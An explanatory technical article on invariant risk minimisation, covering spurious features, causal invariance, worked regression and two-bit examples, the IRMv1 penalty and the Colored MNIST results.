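# Invariant risk minimisation: why predictors that are optimal across environments can still implement different functions

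## What problem is invariant risk minimisation meant to solve?

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) is a way of training machine-learning models on data from several sources, such as different hospitals, countries or cameras. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) proposed it in *Invariant Risk Minimization* to stop models from relying on patterns that hold in the training data but break elsewhere. The idea is that a pattern that stays the same across all the sources is more likely to hold in new data than one whose strength varies between them.

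A thought experiment about cows and camels illustrates the problem. Someone trains a neural network to tell the two apart in photographs, where most of the cows stand in green pastures and most of the camels in deserts. The network then fails on easy pictures of cows on sandy beaches because it has learned to use the colour of the landscape as a shortcut. Training worked as designed, since the shortcut lowers the training error. Even reducing that error to zero may not remove the shortcut. *Against All Likelihood* (Lopez-Paz, 2026), a recent restatement of the problem by one of the inventors of IRM, describes a network that applies the colour rule to most images and memorises the few training examples that contradict it.

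Real systems have failed in this way. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) tested a commercial image tagger on photos of cows. It correctly labelled a cow in an alpine pasture with 99% confidence, but missed or poorly labelled cows on beaches. The researchers then measured the effect using camera traps, which are fixed cameras that photograph passing wildlife. A network trained on pictures from ten locations misclassified 19% of the animals in other pictures from those locations and 41% at new ones, although the mix of species was similar.

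Newer and much larger models have made the same kind of mistake. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models that answer questions about images. OpenAI's o3 answered 85% of ordinary questions correctly, but only 50% of questions about synthetic images containing a misleading object or setting, where guessing would score about 41%. The researchers built the test from another model's errors and kept only cases where the misleading feature clearly reduced accuracy, so the results are a poor guide to how often such mistakes happen, but they show that the mistakes can persist after training on very large and varied data.

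### Environments, risk and spurious features

An environment is one source or condition of data collection, with its own joint distribution of inputs X and labels Y. In one country 80% of the cow pictures might show green pasture, in another 90%. A loss is a number that scores a single prediction against the true label, for instance the squared difference between them. The risk of a predictor f in environment e is its average loss there:

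Rₑ(f) = E[ℓ(f(Xₑ), Yₑ)]

Ordinary training, called empirical risk minimisation (ERM), pools the data and chooses the predictor with the lowest average loss. The usual justification for it assumes that future data will come from the same distribution as the training data. Practitioners often make this true of their test sets by shuffling the data. Arjovsky and colleagues give the example of MNIST, a popular collection of handwritten digits. The digits came from different writers under different conditions, and the makers of MNIST mixed them so that the training and test sets would be similar. The mixing also discarded the evidence about which properties of a digit stay stable from writer to writer. IRM relies on that evidence, so it keeps data from different sources separate.

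A spurious feature is one that predicts the label in training but whose relation to the label can change elsewhere, as with pasture and cows. In statistics, a spurious correlation is a non-causal one, but Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, found that machine-learning researchers seldom rely on that definition. They judge a correlation by whether it is relevant to the task, whether it generalises, whether a human would use it, or whether it does harm. A correlation can be spurious in one sense but not in another. Tides and the brightness of the night sky are correlated because the moon drives both, so the correlation is non-causal, yet it is stable enough to predict with. In contrast, a pneumonia detector relied on the metal token that radiology technicians place in the corner of a chest X-ray. Technicians at different hospitals put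 it in slightly different positions, so it indicated the hospital and hence how common the disease was there. IRM is concerned with generalisation, so the token counts as spurious for its purposes, but the correlation with the tides does not.

The aim is a predictor that works in environments nobody has sampled yet. Arjovsky and colleagues measure success by the worst-case out-of-distribution risk, the highest risk over the whole set of environments under consideration, seen and unseen:

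R_OOD(f) = max Rₑ(f) over all e in E_all

They draw this set generously. It includes hypothetical conditions, even one in which someone switches off the Sun.

Gu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization*, imagine that the background matches the animal in 95% of pictures in one environment and 70% in another. An invariant predictor ignores the background because the rate varies, so it can lose accuracy in any new environment where the background still matches more than half the time. Whether that loss is worth accepting depends on how bad the unseen environments might be.

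### Causes, effects and interventions

The worst case depends on which environments count as possible. Arjovsky and colleagues define these using structural equations, a tool from the study of causation. A structural equation describes how a variable gets its value from its direct causes and random noise. It runs only from cause to effect. For example, altitude affects the temperature at a weather station, but heating the air there would not change the altitude. Each intervention creates a new environment by replacing one or more equations, perhaps by fixing a variable at a constant or increasing its noise.

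*From Statistical to Causal Learning* (2022) compares weather station data from Austria and Switzerland. The two countries may have different mixes of high and low stations, but the average temperature at a given altitude should be much the same in both because the same physics produces it. Predicting altitude from temperature is less dependable, because the best guess depends partly on the mix of stations and can differ between the countries even when the physics is the same.

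This relies on a general assumption, called modularity or autonomy, that changing one mechanism leaves the others unchanged. If the assumption holds and no intervention changes the equation that produces the label, the label has the same relation to its full set of direct causes in every environment. Its relation to its effects can differ between environments, because the way those effects arise can change. Its relation to only some of its direct causes can also differ, because the omitted causes may vary.

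Much of causal theory assumes modularity, meaning that an intervention on one mechanism leaves the others unchanged. *Causality in the human niche* (2025) notes that the standard calculus for predicting the results of interventions is unavailable without this assumption. But the assumption may not hold. *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026) describes mechanisms that adapt to past exposure or respond to internal feedback, and in such a system an intervention in one place can alter a mechanism elsewhere.

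### A worked example

Example 1 of Arjovsky and colleagues has three variables, and the task is to predict Y from X₁ and X₂:

X₁ ← Gaussian(0, σ²)

Y ← X₁ + Gaussian(0, σ²)

X₂ ← Y + Gaussian(0, 1)

The second number in each bracket is a variance. X₁ causes Y, and Y causes X₂. There are two training environments, with σ² = 10 and σ² = 20. The table gives the best least-squares coefficients for each choice of inputs and the resulting mean squared error.

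| Inputs | Coefficients at σ² = 10 | Coefficients at σ² = 20 | Error at σ² = 10 and 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ | 1 | 1 | 10 and 20 |
| X₂ | 20/21 ≈ 0.952 | 40/41 ≈ 0.976 | 0.95 and 0.98 |
| X₁ and X₂ | 1/11 ≈ 0.091 and 10/11 ≈ 0.909 | 1/21 ≈ 0.048 and 20/21 ≈ 0.952 | 0.91 and 0.95 |

In the first row, Y is X₁ plus independent noise, so the best slope is 1 whatever the variance. In the third row, the difference X₂ − X₁ is the sum of the noise in Y, which has variance σ², and the noise in X₂, which has variance 1. The best estimate of the noise in Y is therefore σ²/(σ² + 1) times that difference. Adding this estimate to X₁ gives coefficients of 1/(σ² + 1) on X₁ and σ²/(σ² + 1) on X₂. Using X₂ alone gives a coefficient of σ²/(σ² + ½). The coefficients in both of these regressions depend on σ², so they change with the environment.

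Only the regression on X₁ keeps the same coefficient across environments, but its error on the training data is at least ten times that of the others. Suppose an intervention creates a new environment by replacing the equation for X₂ with the constant 1,000,000. A predictor that puts weight 0.9 on X₂ is now wrong by about 900,000 every time, and its error grows without limit as the constant increases. The rule Ŷ = X₁ is unaffected. It is the only linear rule with a finite worst-case risk across all the environments that Arjovsky and colleagues allow, which include any change to the equations for X₁ and X₂ and any noise variance in Y up to a fixed maximum.

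Stability alone is not enough. A predictor that ignores both inputs and always outputs zero is nearly useless, yet it counts as stable because no other constant predictor has lower error in either environment. The method therefore has to search the stable rules for one with low error.

### Why three familiar methods miss the stable rule

Pooling equal amounts of data from the two environments gives the ERM solution, with coefficients of 1/16 on X₁ and 15/16 on X₂, the same as for a single environment with σ² = 15. Its error is below 1 in both training environments. In a new environment with σ² = 0.1, its error is still about 0.88, while the rule Ŷ = X₁ has an error of 0.1. More data from the same two environments would only make the coefficient estimates more precise.

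A more cautious approach, robust optimisation, minimises the worst risk over the known environments. Here the risk of any fixed linear rule is at least as high at σ² = 20 as at σ² = 10, so the method returns the best rule for the noisier environment, with 20/21 of the weight on X₂. Some versions first subtract a baseline from each risk so that a noisy environment does not dominate. With the variance of Y as the baseline, the method instead returns the best rule for σ² = 10, with 10/11 of the weight on X₂. Arjovsky and colleagues prove a general result: under regularity conditions, the robust solution is a stationary point of some weighted average of the training risks. In the example, minimising any such average puts between 10/11 and 20/21 of the weight on X₂, never close to zero. Robust optimisation protects against mixtures of the training environments, but the dangerous environments lie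 outside that range.

Feature matching, a common strategy in domain adaptation (transferring a model from one data source to another), learns a representation of the inputs that has the same distribution in every environment. But X₁, the one input worth keeping, has variance 10 in one environment and 20 in the other, so the method would have to discard it. In fact, every non-zero linear combination of X₁ and X₂ has a larger variance in the second environment, so exact matching leaves no linear feature.

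The same strategy can fail when only the share of each label changes. Suppose 50% of examples are positive in the first source and 90% in the second. If a classifier uses matched features and predicts the right share of positives in the first source, it must also label half the examples positive in the second, so it gets at least 40% of those wrong. (Arjovsky and colleagues put its accuracy at no more than 20%, which looks like a slip, since the arithmetic allows up to 60%.) The relation between features and label should stay fixed, even if the features themselves become more or less common.

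### The forerunner: invariant causal prediction

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, had already turned this idea into a statistical procedure meant to find the direct causes of a target variable. For every subset of the input variables, including the empty one, the method tests whether a single regression fits all environments, with the same coefficients and the same distribution of residuals (the differences between actual and predicted values). It returns only the variables common to all the subsets that pass.

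Taking the intersection in the last step protects against returning variables that aren't direct causes. If the true direct causes satisfy the invariance assumption, the subset made up of exactly those causes passes the test with high probability, and when it passes, the intersection can contain only true causes. With tests at the 5% level, there is at least a 95% chance that every variable returned is a true direct cause. However, the method may return very few variables. Given only one environment, it returns none, because the empty subset passes trivially.

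A modified version of Example 1 illustrates the procedure. The noise variance of Y stays at 10, and only the variance of X₁ changes, from 10 to 20. With enough data, the empty subset fails because the variance of Y changes, and X₂ alone fails because its coefficient changes from 20/21 to 30/31. X₁ alone passes, and so does the pair, whose coefficients are 1/11 and 10/11 in both environments because the equation for X₂ doesn't change. The intersection of the two accepted subsets is X₁, which is the correct answer.

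The procedure fails on the original example because the noise in Y has variance 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. The residuals therefore differ even for the true cause, and with enough data every subset fails. Arjovsky and colleagues wanted a method that tolerates such changes, because noise levels vary in real problems without changing the best prediction rule.

Photographs are harder for a method that can only keep or drop its inputs. The inputs are hundreds of thousands of pixels, but the causal relations are between the objects photographed, not between the pixels. A cow can appear anywhere in the frame, so no fixed subset of pixels represents its shape. The useful variables are functions of many pixels, which such a method cannot construct.

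The search also takes a lot of computation. Twenty variables have about a million subsets, and each further variable doubles the number. Peters and colleagues suggest capping the number of causes or screening the variables first, which helps with tables of measurements but hardly at all with images. A better general algorithm is unlikely to remove this problem. Gu and colleagues proved that just deciding whether any non-trivial invariant linear predictor exists across two environments is NP-hard, so no method can solve every case quickly unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. The result holds even when the environments contain enough information to determine the answer.

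IRM replaces the search over subsets with learning a representation, a transformation of the raw input into features, on which the same final classifier is best in every training environment. This makes the idea usable with neural networks but removes the safeguard of the intersection. In the modified example, two different rules passed the test, Ŷ = X₁ and Ŷ = X₁/11 + 10X₂/11. The second has less than a tenth of the error of the first in both environments, but it fails as soon as something disturbs X₂. Peters and colleagues could intersect two short lists of variables, but there is no comparably simple way to intersect all the functions a neural network can compute. Lopez-Paz calls the IRM problem "doubly underspecified", because the training data cover only some of the environments and include only finitely many examples from each. It is therefore unclear whether stability across the training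 environments picks out one function or leaves several that disagree on new data.

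## What does the objective require, and which predictors satisfy it?

Whether one function or several pass the test depends on what exactly the test is. Arjovsky and colleagues write it as an optimisation problem with further optimisation problems inside it:

minimise Σ Rₑ(w∘Φ) over Φ and w, summing over every e in E_tr

subject to w ∈ argmin Rₑ(w̄∘Φ) over all heads w̄, for every e in E_tr

E_tr is the set of training environments. The representation Φ turns an input x into features Φ(x), the head w turns those features into a prediction, and the whole predictor w∘Φ maps x to w(Φ(x)). Rₑ is the average loss in environment e, as before. w̄ is any rival head, and "argmin" is the set of heads with the lowest risk. In *Invariant Risk Minimization Games*, Ahuja, Shanmugam and colleagues (2020) write the constraint as inequalities, Rₑ(w∘Φ) ≤ Rₑ(w̄∘Φ), one for each environment and each rival head.

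The problem has two levels because checking a candidate means solving an inner problem in each environment, which is to find the best head. Every change to Φ changes those inner problems. This makes the ideal objective very hard to optimise, so in practice people use an approximation called IRMv1.

The constraint requires the head to be optimal in every environment given the representation, but it doesn't require the whole predictor to be the best available. In Example 1, if Φ keeps only X₁, the best head in both environments returns X₁ unchanged. No head can recover the discarded X₂, so Ŷ = X₁ satisfies the constraint even though it is far from optimal in either environment. Its error also doubles from one environment to the other, so the constraint doesn't require equal risk across environments.

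If Φ kept all the inputs, the constraint would require a single predictor to be the best in every environment. *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization* (Wald, Feder and colleagues, 2021) points out that such a predictor need not exist. None exists in Example 1, because the best coefficients on the two inputs change with the environment.

### Why a shared head means a shared expected label

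For the common loss functions, the constraint reduces to a condition on the data that makes no mention of heads. Fix a representation and one environment. If the head can be any function, it can choose its output separately for each feature value h, so the best head minimises the average loss among the examples with that value. For squared loss, this average splits into two parts:

E[(w(h) − Y)² | Φ(X) = h] = Var(Y | Φ(X) = h) + (w(h) − E[Y | Φ(X) = h])²

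The head cannot change the variance, but it makes the other term zero by returning the expected label given h. For logistic loss, a standard loss for classification, if the labels are 1 and −1 and m is the expected label given h, the best output is log((1 + m)/(1 − m)), the logarithm of the odds that the label is 1. Each value of m gives a different output, so two environments have the same best output at h exactly when they have the same m.

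One head can therefore be optimal in two environments, e and e′, if and only if

Eₑ[Y | Φ(X) = h] = Eₑ′[Y | Φ(X) = h]

for every h that can occur in both. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, give this proof and deal with an awkward case. If the features determine the label completely, m is 1 or −1, the log-odds are infinite, and no best head exists under logistic loss. They then ask only for heads that come as close as one likes to the lowest possible risk in all environments at once.

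The condition applies only to feature values that occur in both environments, so a representation can satisfy it by keeping information that identifies the environment. Suppose every photograph has the name of the country printed in a corner and the representation keeps it. No feature value then occurs in both countries, so the representation satisfies the condition whatever else it keeps, and the head can apply a different rule to each country.

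### Matching the whole distribution

A stricter condition asks for the entire distribution of the label given the features to match, and not only its mean. If E is a random variable recording which environment an example came from, the condition is

Y ⟂ E | Φ(X)

The label is independent of the environment given the representation, meaning that once the features are known, knowing which environment an example came from doesn't help predict its label. With two possible labels, this is no stronger than requiring the label's conditional mean to match across environments, because the mean determines the distribution. With more classes and cross-entropy loss (logistic loss extended to several classes), the best head outputs the probability of every class, so IRM with unrestricted heads again reduces to this independence, as Lopez-Paz notes.

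The two conditions are not equivalent when the label is a number and the loss is squared error. In Example 1, X₁ satisfies the condition on expected labels but not the stricter one, because the label noise varies between environments. IRM was meant to allow this variation.

Researchers call both conditions invariance. Koyama and Yamaguchi (2020) use the stricter one in *When can we formulate the Out-of-Distribution Generalization problem as an invariance problem?* Toyota and Fukumizu (2023) also use it in *Out-of-Distribution Optimality of Invariant Risk Minimization*, and they point out the difference. For regression, a theorem about one condition doesn't automatically apply to the other.

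*Convex Mixed-Integer Programming for Invariant Predictions from Multi-environment Data* (2026) uses a weaker version of the requirement. It considers representations that only select some of the inputs, and under squared loss reduces the IRM condition to equal least-squares coefficients across environments. If the true relation is curved, the coefficients of a straight-line fit can agree even where the expected labels differ. According to the paper, more subsets of inputs may therefore satisfy a condition based on coefficients alone, so finding the true causes takes stronger assumptions.

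### The invariant set

Kamath and colleagues collect all the predictors that pass into one set. For a collection of environments E, the invariant set I(E) contains every function f that someone could write as w∘Φ with w optimal, given Φ, in each environment of E. IRM then becomes a single line:

minimise Σ Rₑ(f) over f in I(E_tr), summing over every e in E_tr

The set depends on the loss and on which heads and representations are allowed. Here both can be any function.

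Under squared loss, if w(h) is the expected label at every feature value h, then the expected label over all the feature values where w outputs a is also a. So a function f is in the invariant set exactly when, in every environment, the examples on which it outputs any value a have an average label of a. For a classifier that outputs probabilities, this property is calibration, and Wald and colleagues build their method on it. In their example, a classifier gives a group of patients a 0.9 probability of illness, but 85% of such patients are ill in one hospital and 95% in another, so the classifier isn't calibrated in either.

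Adding environments can only shrink the invariant set, because each one adds a condition and removes none. Example 1 shows how this works. With the original two environments, the set contains at least three rules:

- Ŷ = X₁
- the zero rule, Ŷ = 0
- a clipped rule that returns X₁ when it is above 1 or below −1, and 0 otherwise.

The clipped rule satisfies the objective because X₁ is symmetric around zero in both environments, so the labels average 0 wherever the rule outputs 0. Adding an environment in which an intervention holds X₁ at 0.5 rules out both the zero rule and the clipped rule, because they output 0 there while the average label is 0.5. The rule Ŷ = X₁ outputs 0.5, so it still satisfies the objective.

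If E_all is the set of all environments of interest, then I(E_all) is a subset of I(E_tr). If the training distributions are known exactly, IRM never excludes a predictor that is invariant across E_all. But it may admit others, such as one that relies on a stable proxy, a spurious feature whose relation to the label happens not to change across the training environments.

The guarantees for new environments depend on closing this gap. Arjovsky's thesis, *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* (2021), proves a simple bound. Suppose the loss never exceeds C, the average training loss is at most δ₁ at every feature value, and the label distributions given the features differ by at most δ₂ between any two environments in E_all. The risk in any new environment is then at most δ₁ + Cδ₂. As Arjovsky acknowledges, nobody can check the condition on δ₂ from training data alone, because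 it covers unseen environments.

Toyota and Fukumizu face the same difficulty. They prove that the solution of IRM, with the stricter notion of invariance, minimises the worst-case risk under four conditions. One of these is that the representations invariant across the training environments are exactly those invariant across all environments. Their setting is very general and doesn't require linear equations or Gaussian noise, but they leave open what kind of training environments would satisfy that condition there.

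### The constant predictor and the choice by training loss

A representation that discards all information about the input has only one feature value, so the test compares the overall average label across environments. If that average is the same in every environment, the constant predictor that outputs it is invariant. When the share of each label changes between environments, no single constant is best in all of them, so a constant predictor is not invariant.

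*Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025) adds that a model making random predictions would also meet the condition on expected labels. This too holds only if the average label is the same in every environment, because random outputs carry no information about the label, so the expected label given the output is just the environment's average label.

In *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) construct a problem in which many directions in the input space are invariant but don't predict the label. They rule these out by scoring each direction on its predictive power minus a penalty for any change across environments.

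IRM avoids useless predictors through its outer level, which selects the invariant predictor with the lowest training loss. Any predictor that uses some stable information about the label has a lower loss than a constant. Koyama and Yamaguchi make the same choice in information-theoretic terms. They look for the invariant feature that carries the most information about the label and call the result the maximal invariant predictor, which *Heterogeneous Risk Minimization* (2021) also uses. Koyama and Yamaguchi show that this predictor minimises the worst-case risk if every invariant feature is a function of one common invariant feature and the environments meet a further condition. Without a common feature, there may be several candidates, because two features can each be invariant while the pair is not.

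Models learn to use spurious features because doing so lowers training loss. In the modified version of Example 1, where only the variance of X₁ changes, the invariant set contains the zero rule and the two rules that passed the earlier test, Ŷ = X₁ and Ŷ = X₁/11 + 10X₂/11. The last rule has the lowest training loss, so IRM selects it over the causal rule, Ŷ = X₁, even though it relies on X₂. The outer level helps to find the best stable rule only if the constraint has already removed the unstable ones.

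### One function written in many ways, and many functions

The IRM problem has many solutions even when it singles out one predictor. The rule Ŷ = X₁ results from a representation that keeps X₁ and a head that returns it unchanged, and also from a representation that doubles X₁ and a head that halves it. In general, for any invertible map Ψ,

w∘Φ = (w∘Ψ⁻¹)∘(Ψ∘Φ)

so a change to the representation can be undone in the head. The number of features can vary as well. The rule X₁/11 + 10X₂/11 is a linear head on two features, but a representation could equally well compute the whole sum and pass on a single number.

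This multiplicity is harmless because all the versions make the same prediction on every possible input. It doesn't affect which functions belong to the invariant set, since the calibration test depends only on a function's outputs. Ahuja and colleagues accordingly define one set of representation-head pairs and another of the resulting predictors, in which pairs that produce the same function count once.

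The invariant set can also contain functions that make different predictions, like the three rules in the modified example. They all satisfy the constraint in the training environments but can give opposite answers in a new one. Two of them may even have the same training loss, in which case the objective doesn't favour either.

### The two-bit model

The two-bit model of Kamath and colleagues is small enough to list every possible representation. The label Y is 1 or −1 with equal probability. Each of the two features is a copy of the label with random errors:

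X₁ = Y, with the sign flipped with probability α

X₂ = Y, with the sign flipped with probability βₑ

The errors are independent of each other and of the label. The rate α is the same in every environment, while βₑ depends on the environment. The model is a simplified version of Colored MNIST, a test problem Arjovsky and colleagues made by colouring handwritten digits red or green. X₁ stands for the digit's shape (0–4 or 5–9) and X₂ for its colour.

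We write each environment as the pair (α, βₑ). The training environments are (0.25, 0.1) and (0.25, 0.2), so colour predicts the label correctly 90% of the time in the first and 80% in the second, while shape does so only 75% of the time in both.

In the first environment, both features equal 1 in 0.75 × 0.9 = 0.675 of the examples whose label is 1, and in 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.025 of those whose label is −1. The labels are equally common, so the expected label for this input is (0.675 − 0.025)/(0.675 + 0.025) ≈ 0.929. The table gives expected labels, calculated in the same way, for five representations. Where a row shows X₁ or X₂, reversing the signs of the features shown reverses the sign of the expected label.

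| The representation keeps | Feature value | Expected label at β = 0.1 | Expected label at β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ | X₁ = 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| X₂ | X₂ = 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| X₁ and X₂ | X₁ = 1, X₂ = 1 | 0.929 | 0.846 |
| X₁ and X₂ | X₁ = 1, X₂ = −1 | −0.5 | −0.143 |
| the product X₁X₂ | 1 or −1 | 0 | 0 |
| nothing | the only value | 0 | 0 |

X₂ fails, alone or together with X₁, because the expected label given the features used changes with β. X₁ passes, and so does the product X₁X₂. The product is 1 when both features are right or both are wrong, and −1 when exactly one is wrong, so it gives some information about the errors but none about the label.

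No other representation meets the requirement. Only the way a representation groups the four possible inputs matters, and there are 15 ways to group them. A representation fails if it leaves any input in a group of its own, because the expected label at each single input changes with β. That rules out 11 of the 15, including the one that keeps both features. Of the remaining four, one puts all the inputs in a single group and the other three split them into two pairs, by X₁, by X₂ or by their product.

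Three representations therefore pass, but they lead to only two predictors. If the representation keeps only the product or keeps nothing, the best head always outputs 0. If it keeps X₁, the best head outputs 0.5 when X₁ = 1 and −0.5 when X₁ = −1. Under logistic loss, these last two outputs would be log 3 ≈ 1.10 and −1.10.

Kamath and colleagues measure loss as half the squared error. The X₁ rule has a loss of 0.375 in both training environments and the zero rule 0.5, so IRM chooses the X₁ rule. ERM pools the data, which amounts to training with β = 0.15, and uses both features. The two methods make these predictions:

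| Input | ERM | IRM |
|---|---|---|
| X₁ = 1, X₂ = 1 | 0.889 | 0.5 |
| X₁ = 1, X₂ = −1 | −0.308 | 0.5 |
| X₁ = −1, X₂ = 1 | 0.308 | −0.5 |
| X₁ = −1, X₂ = −1 | −0.889 | −0.5 |

When shape and colour disagree, the sign of ERM's prediction follows the colour. This helps in training, but in a new environment with β = 0.9, the colour, and therefore ERM's prediction, is wrong nine times out of ten.

| Rule | Loss at β = 0.1 | Loss at β = 0.2 | Loss at β = 0.9 |
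|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.167 | 0.269 | 0.985 |
| IRM (X₁ rule) | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| Zero rule | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

At β = 0.9, ERM does worse than a rule that ignores its input. IRM protects against this, but it does worse than ERM when β is low. ERM's loss rises linearly with β and reaches IRM's loss of 0.375 only at about β = 0.30, so ERM is the better choice in any new environment where the colour is wrong less often than that.

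Kamath and colleagues prove that, in this model, any two different values of β leave the same invariant set as all values between 0 and 1 together, so adding environments of the same type would not shrink the set further. But if the colour had been wrong 10% of the time in both training environments, all 15 representations would have passed, and IRM would have returned the same rule as ERM.

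## How is the objective trained, and does the trainable version accept other predictors?

The two-bit model has only 15 representations, so each one can be checked. A network that processes photographs has far too many to check, so it has to learn by gradient descent, which changes the network's weights in small steps that reduce some number. The IRM constraint doesn't provide such a number, because a head is either optimal in every environment or it isn't. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore replaced the constraint with a smooth penalty and called the result IRMv1. IRMv1 is practical to train, but it accepts some predictors that the ideal objective rejects.

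### Turning the constraint into a penalty

The derivation starts from a penalised loss:

minimise Σ [Rₑ(w∘Φ) + λ·D(w, Φ, e)] over Φ and w, summing over every e in E_tr

D measures how far the head w is from being optimal in environment e. The penalty weight λ sets how much D counts relative to the training loss. With λ = 0 the method is ERM, and a very large λ should come close to enforcing the constraint.

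The difficulty is choosing D. If the head is linear and the loss is squared error, the best head in each environment has a formula, the usual least-squares solution:

wₑ = E[Φ(Xₑ)Φ(Xₑ)ᵀ]⁻¹ E[Φ(Xₑ)Yₑ]

The natural choice for D is then the squared distance between the two heads, ‖w − wₑ‖². Arjovsky and colleagues use Example 1 to show why this fails. Let the representation be the pair (X₁, cX₂), where c controls how strongly X₂ comes through, and let the head be (1, 0), which returns X₁. The right representation has c = 0. For any other c, the best head cancels the scaling by dividing its second weight by c. In the environment with σ² = 10, the best head is (1/11, 10/(11c)), so the penalty is

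(10/11)² × (1 + 1/c²)

This is 1.65 at c = 1, about 83 at c = 0.1 and more than 8,000 at c = 0.01. At c = 0 it suddenly drops to zero, because the second feature has vanished and (1, 0) is optimal. The penalty therefore grows without limit on the way to the right answer, and gradient descent moves away from it. Larger values of c lower the penalty. (Arjovsky and colleagues describe it as approaching zero, but with these numbers it levels off at 0.83.)

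The trouble comes from the matrix inverse, so they remove it. The best head satisfies the normal equations of least squares, E[ΦΦᵀ]w = E[ΦY], and the new penalty measures how badly a head violates them:

D_lin(w, Φ, e) = ‖E[Φ(Xₑ)Φ(Xₑ)ᵀ]w − E[Φ(Xₑ)Yₑ]‖²

In the same example, this is 100c² in one environment and 400c² in the other, both smooth curves with their minimum at c = 0. D_lin is zero exactly when the head is optimal, so the change makes the penalty easier to minimise without changing which heads have zero penalty.

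### Why the head can be the number 1

Training could shrink the penalty D_lin towards zero without making the predictor any more stable. For example, dividing all the features by 10 and multiplying the head by 10 leaves every prediction unchanged but cuts the penalty by a factor of 100.

Fixing the head closes the loophole. In principle, this doesn't restrict which predictors can be expressed, because the representation can compensate for any such change to the head. The head could be fixed at (1, 0, …, 0), for example, which ignores every feature except the first. The representation then needs to produce only a single number, with the head fixed at 1.

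It seems odd that a head with nothing to adjust could test for invariance. Arjovsky and colleagues justify it for linear predictors in their Theorem 4. Let v be the coefficients of a linear rule, and let its risk Rₑ(v) be convex and differentiable in each environment. The theorem states that v consists of a linear representation and a linear head that is optimal in every environment if and only if

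v·∇Rₑ(v) = 0 for every environment e

The gradient ∇Rₑ(v) lists how fast the risk changes as each coefficient increases. The condition means the risk has zero slope along the direction of v, so scaling all the predictions slightly up or down would not lower the risk.

The proof starts with the linear rules that a linear representation can produce with different heads. These rules form a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional equivalent through zero. If the head is optimal, no small move within this set lowers the risk, so the gradient is perpendicular to every rule in the set, including v. Conversely, suppose the gradients in all environments are perpendicular to v. Then a representation that computes only v·x is enough, because its heads can only rescale v. Since the risk is convex and its slope along v is zero, no rescaling lowers it.

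The causal rule in Example 1 has v = (1, 0), and its gradients are (0, −20) and (0, −40). Putting some weight on X₂ would lower the risk in both environments, but rescaling it would not, so the rule passes.

### IRMv1

With the head fixed at 1, D_lin is proportional to the square of a derivative, namely the rate at which the risk changes when all the outputs are multiplied by a number w close to 1. This derivative exists for other losses too, which gives the final method:

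minimise Σ [Rₑ(f) + λ·(d/dw Rₑ(w·f) at w = 1)²] over f, summing over every e in E_tr

The network f is now the entire predictor, and w is a dummy head fixed at 1. If the network has several outputs, the same w multiplies all of them.

Training uses random batches of examples, so each batch gives only a noisy estimate of the slope. Squaring that estimate would overstate the penalty on average, because the expected value of the square is the true slope squared plus the variance of the estimate. Arjovsky and colleagues instead draw two batches from the same environment and multiply their estimates. The errors are independent, so the product is right on average. Their sample code shuffles the data, then uses the examples in even positions for one estimate and those in odd positions for the other. It also multiplies the training loss by 0.00001, which is equivalent to setting λ to 100,000.

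### Why training can end in different places

For squared loss, the condition in Theorem 4 is a quadratic equation in v. Its solutions form an ellipse with two inputs and an ellipsoid with more. Each environment has its own ellipse or ellipsoid, and the penalty is zero only where all of them meet. They always meet at v = 0, the rule that outputs zero.

In Example 1, a rule v₁X₁ + v₂X₂ passes in an environment if

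v₁² + 2v₁v₂ + (2 + 1/σ²)v₂² = v₁ + 2v₂

Subtracting the equation for σ² = 20 from the one for σ² = 10 leaves v₂²/20 = 0, so v₂ is 0 and v₁ must be 0 or 1. The two ellipses therefore touch at exactly two points, the zero rule and the causal rule. The total penalty is zero at both points but 125 at the rule halfway between them, Ŷ = X₁/2. The problem is therefore non-convex even for linear rules, and the result of gradient descent can depend on where it starts.

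With any finite penalty weight λ, the minimum of the IRMv1 objective also keeps some weight on X₂. Near the causal rule, adding a small weight v₂ on X₂ reduces the training loss in proportion to v₂, but the penalty rises only with the fourth power of v₂ because the ellipses touch there without crossing. The coefficient on X₂ at the minimum is about 0.12 with λ = 10,000 and about 0.03 with λ = 1,000,000.

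Wang, He and Cui (2026), in *From Objectives to What Models Learn*, find the same kind of residue in a more general analysis, which borrows its mathematics from the physics of phase transitions. They consider a model whose coefficient on a spurious feature is the product of two trainable weights, as in a small two-layer network. Suppose the coefficient is k and the risk is a constant minus ck plus qk²/2, where c is the strength of the feature's relation to the label and q its average square. The IRMv1 penalty is then

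(qk² − ck)² = c²k² − 2cqk³ + q²k⁴

Near zero, the two weights are proportional to each other, so k scales as the square of either one, and the penalty's leading term is fourth order in that weight. Whether the model starts to use the spurious feature depends on second-order terms, which the penalty doesn't affect. The penalty can therefore shrink the spurious coefficient but cannot remove it at any finite λ. Some other penalties, such as one that compares the average features between environments, have a second-order term and can eliminate the feature at a finite penalty strength.

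The negative middle term makes the effect of λ harder to predict at larger coefficients. Wang and colleagues predicted that reliance on the spurious feature might not fall steadily as λ rises and might drop sharply when λ is large. They observed non-monotonic paths for IRMv1 in simple models with one stable and one spurious feature, and the general pattern also appeared in small neural networks.

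### The original Colored MNIST experiment

In 2019, Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRMv1 on Colored MNIST, the image version of the two-bit model, using the same error rates as the earlier worked example. Because of random label noise, the digit's shape predicted the wrong label 25% of the time. Its colour predicted the wrong label 20% and 10% of the time in the two training environments and 90% in the test environment.

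| Method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRMv1 | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on grayscale images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible invariant rule | 75% | 75% |

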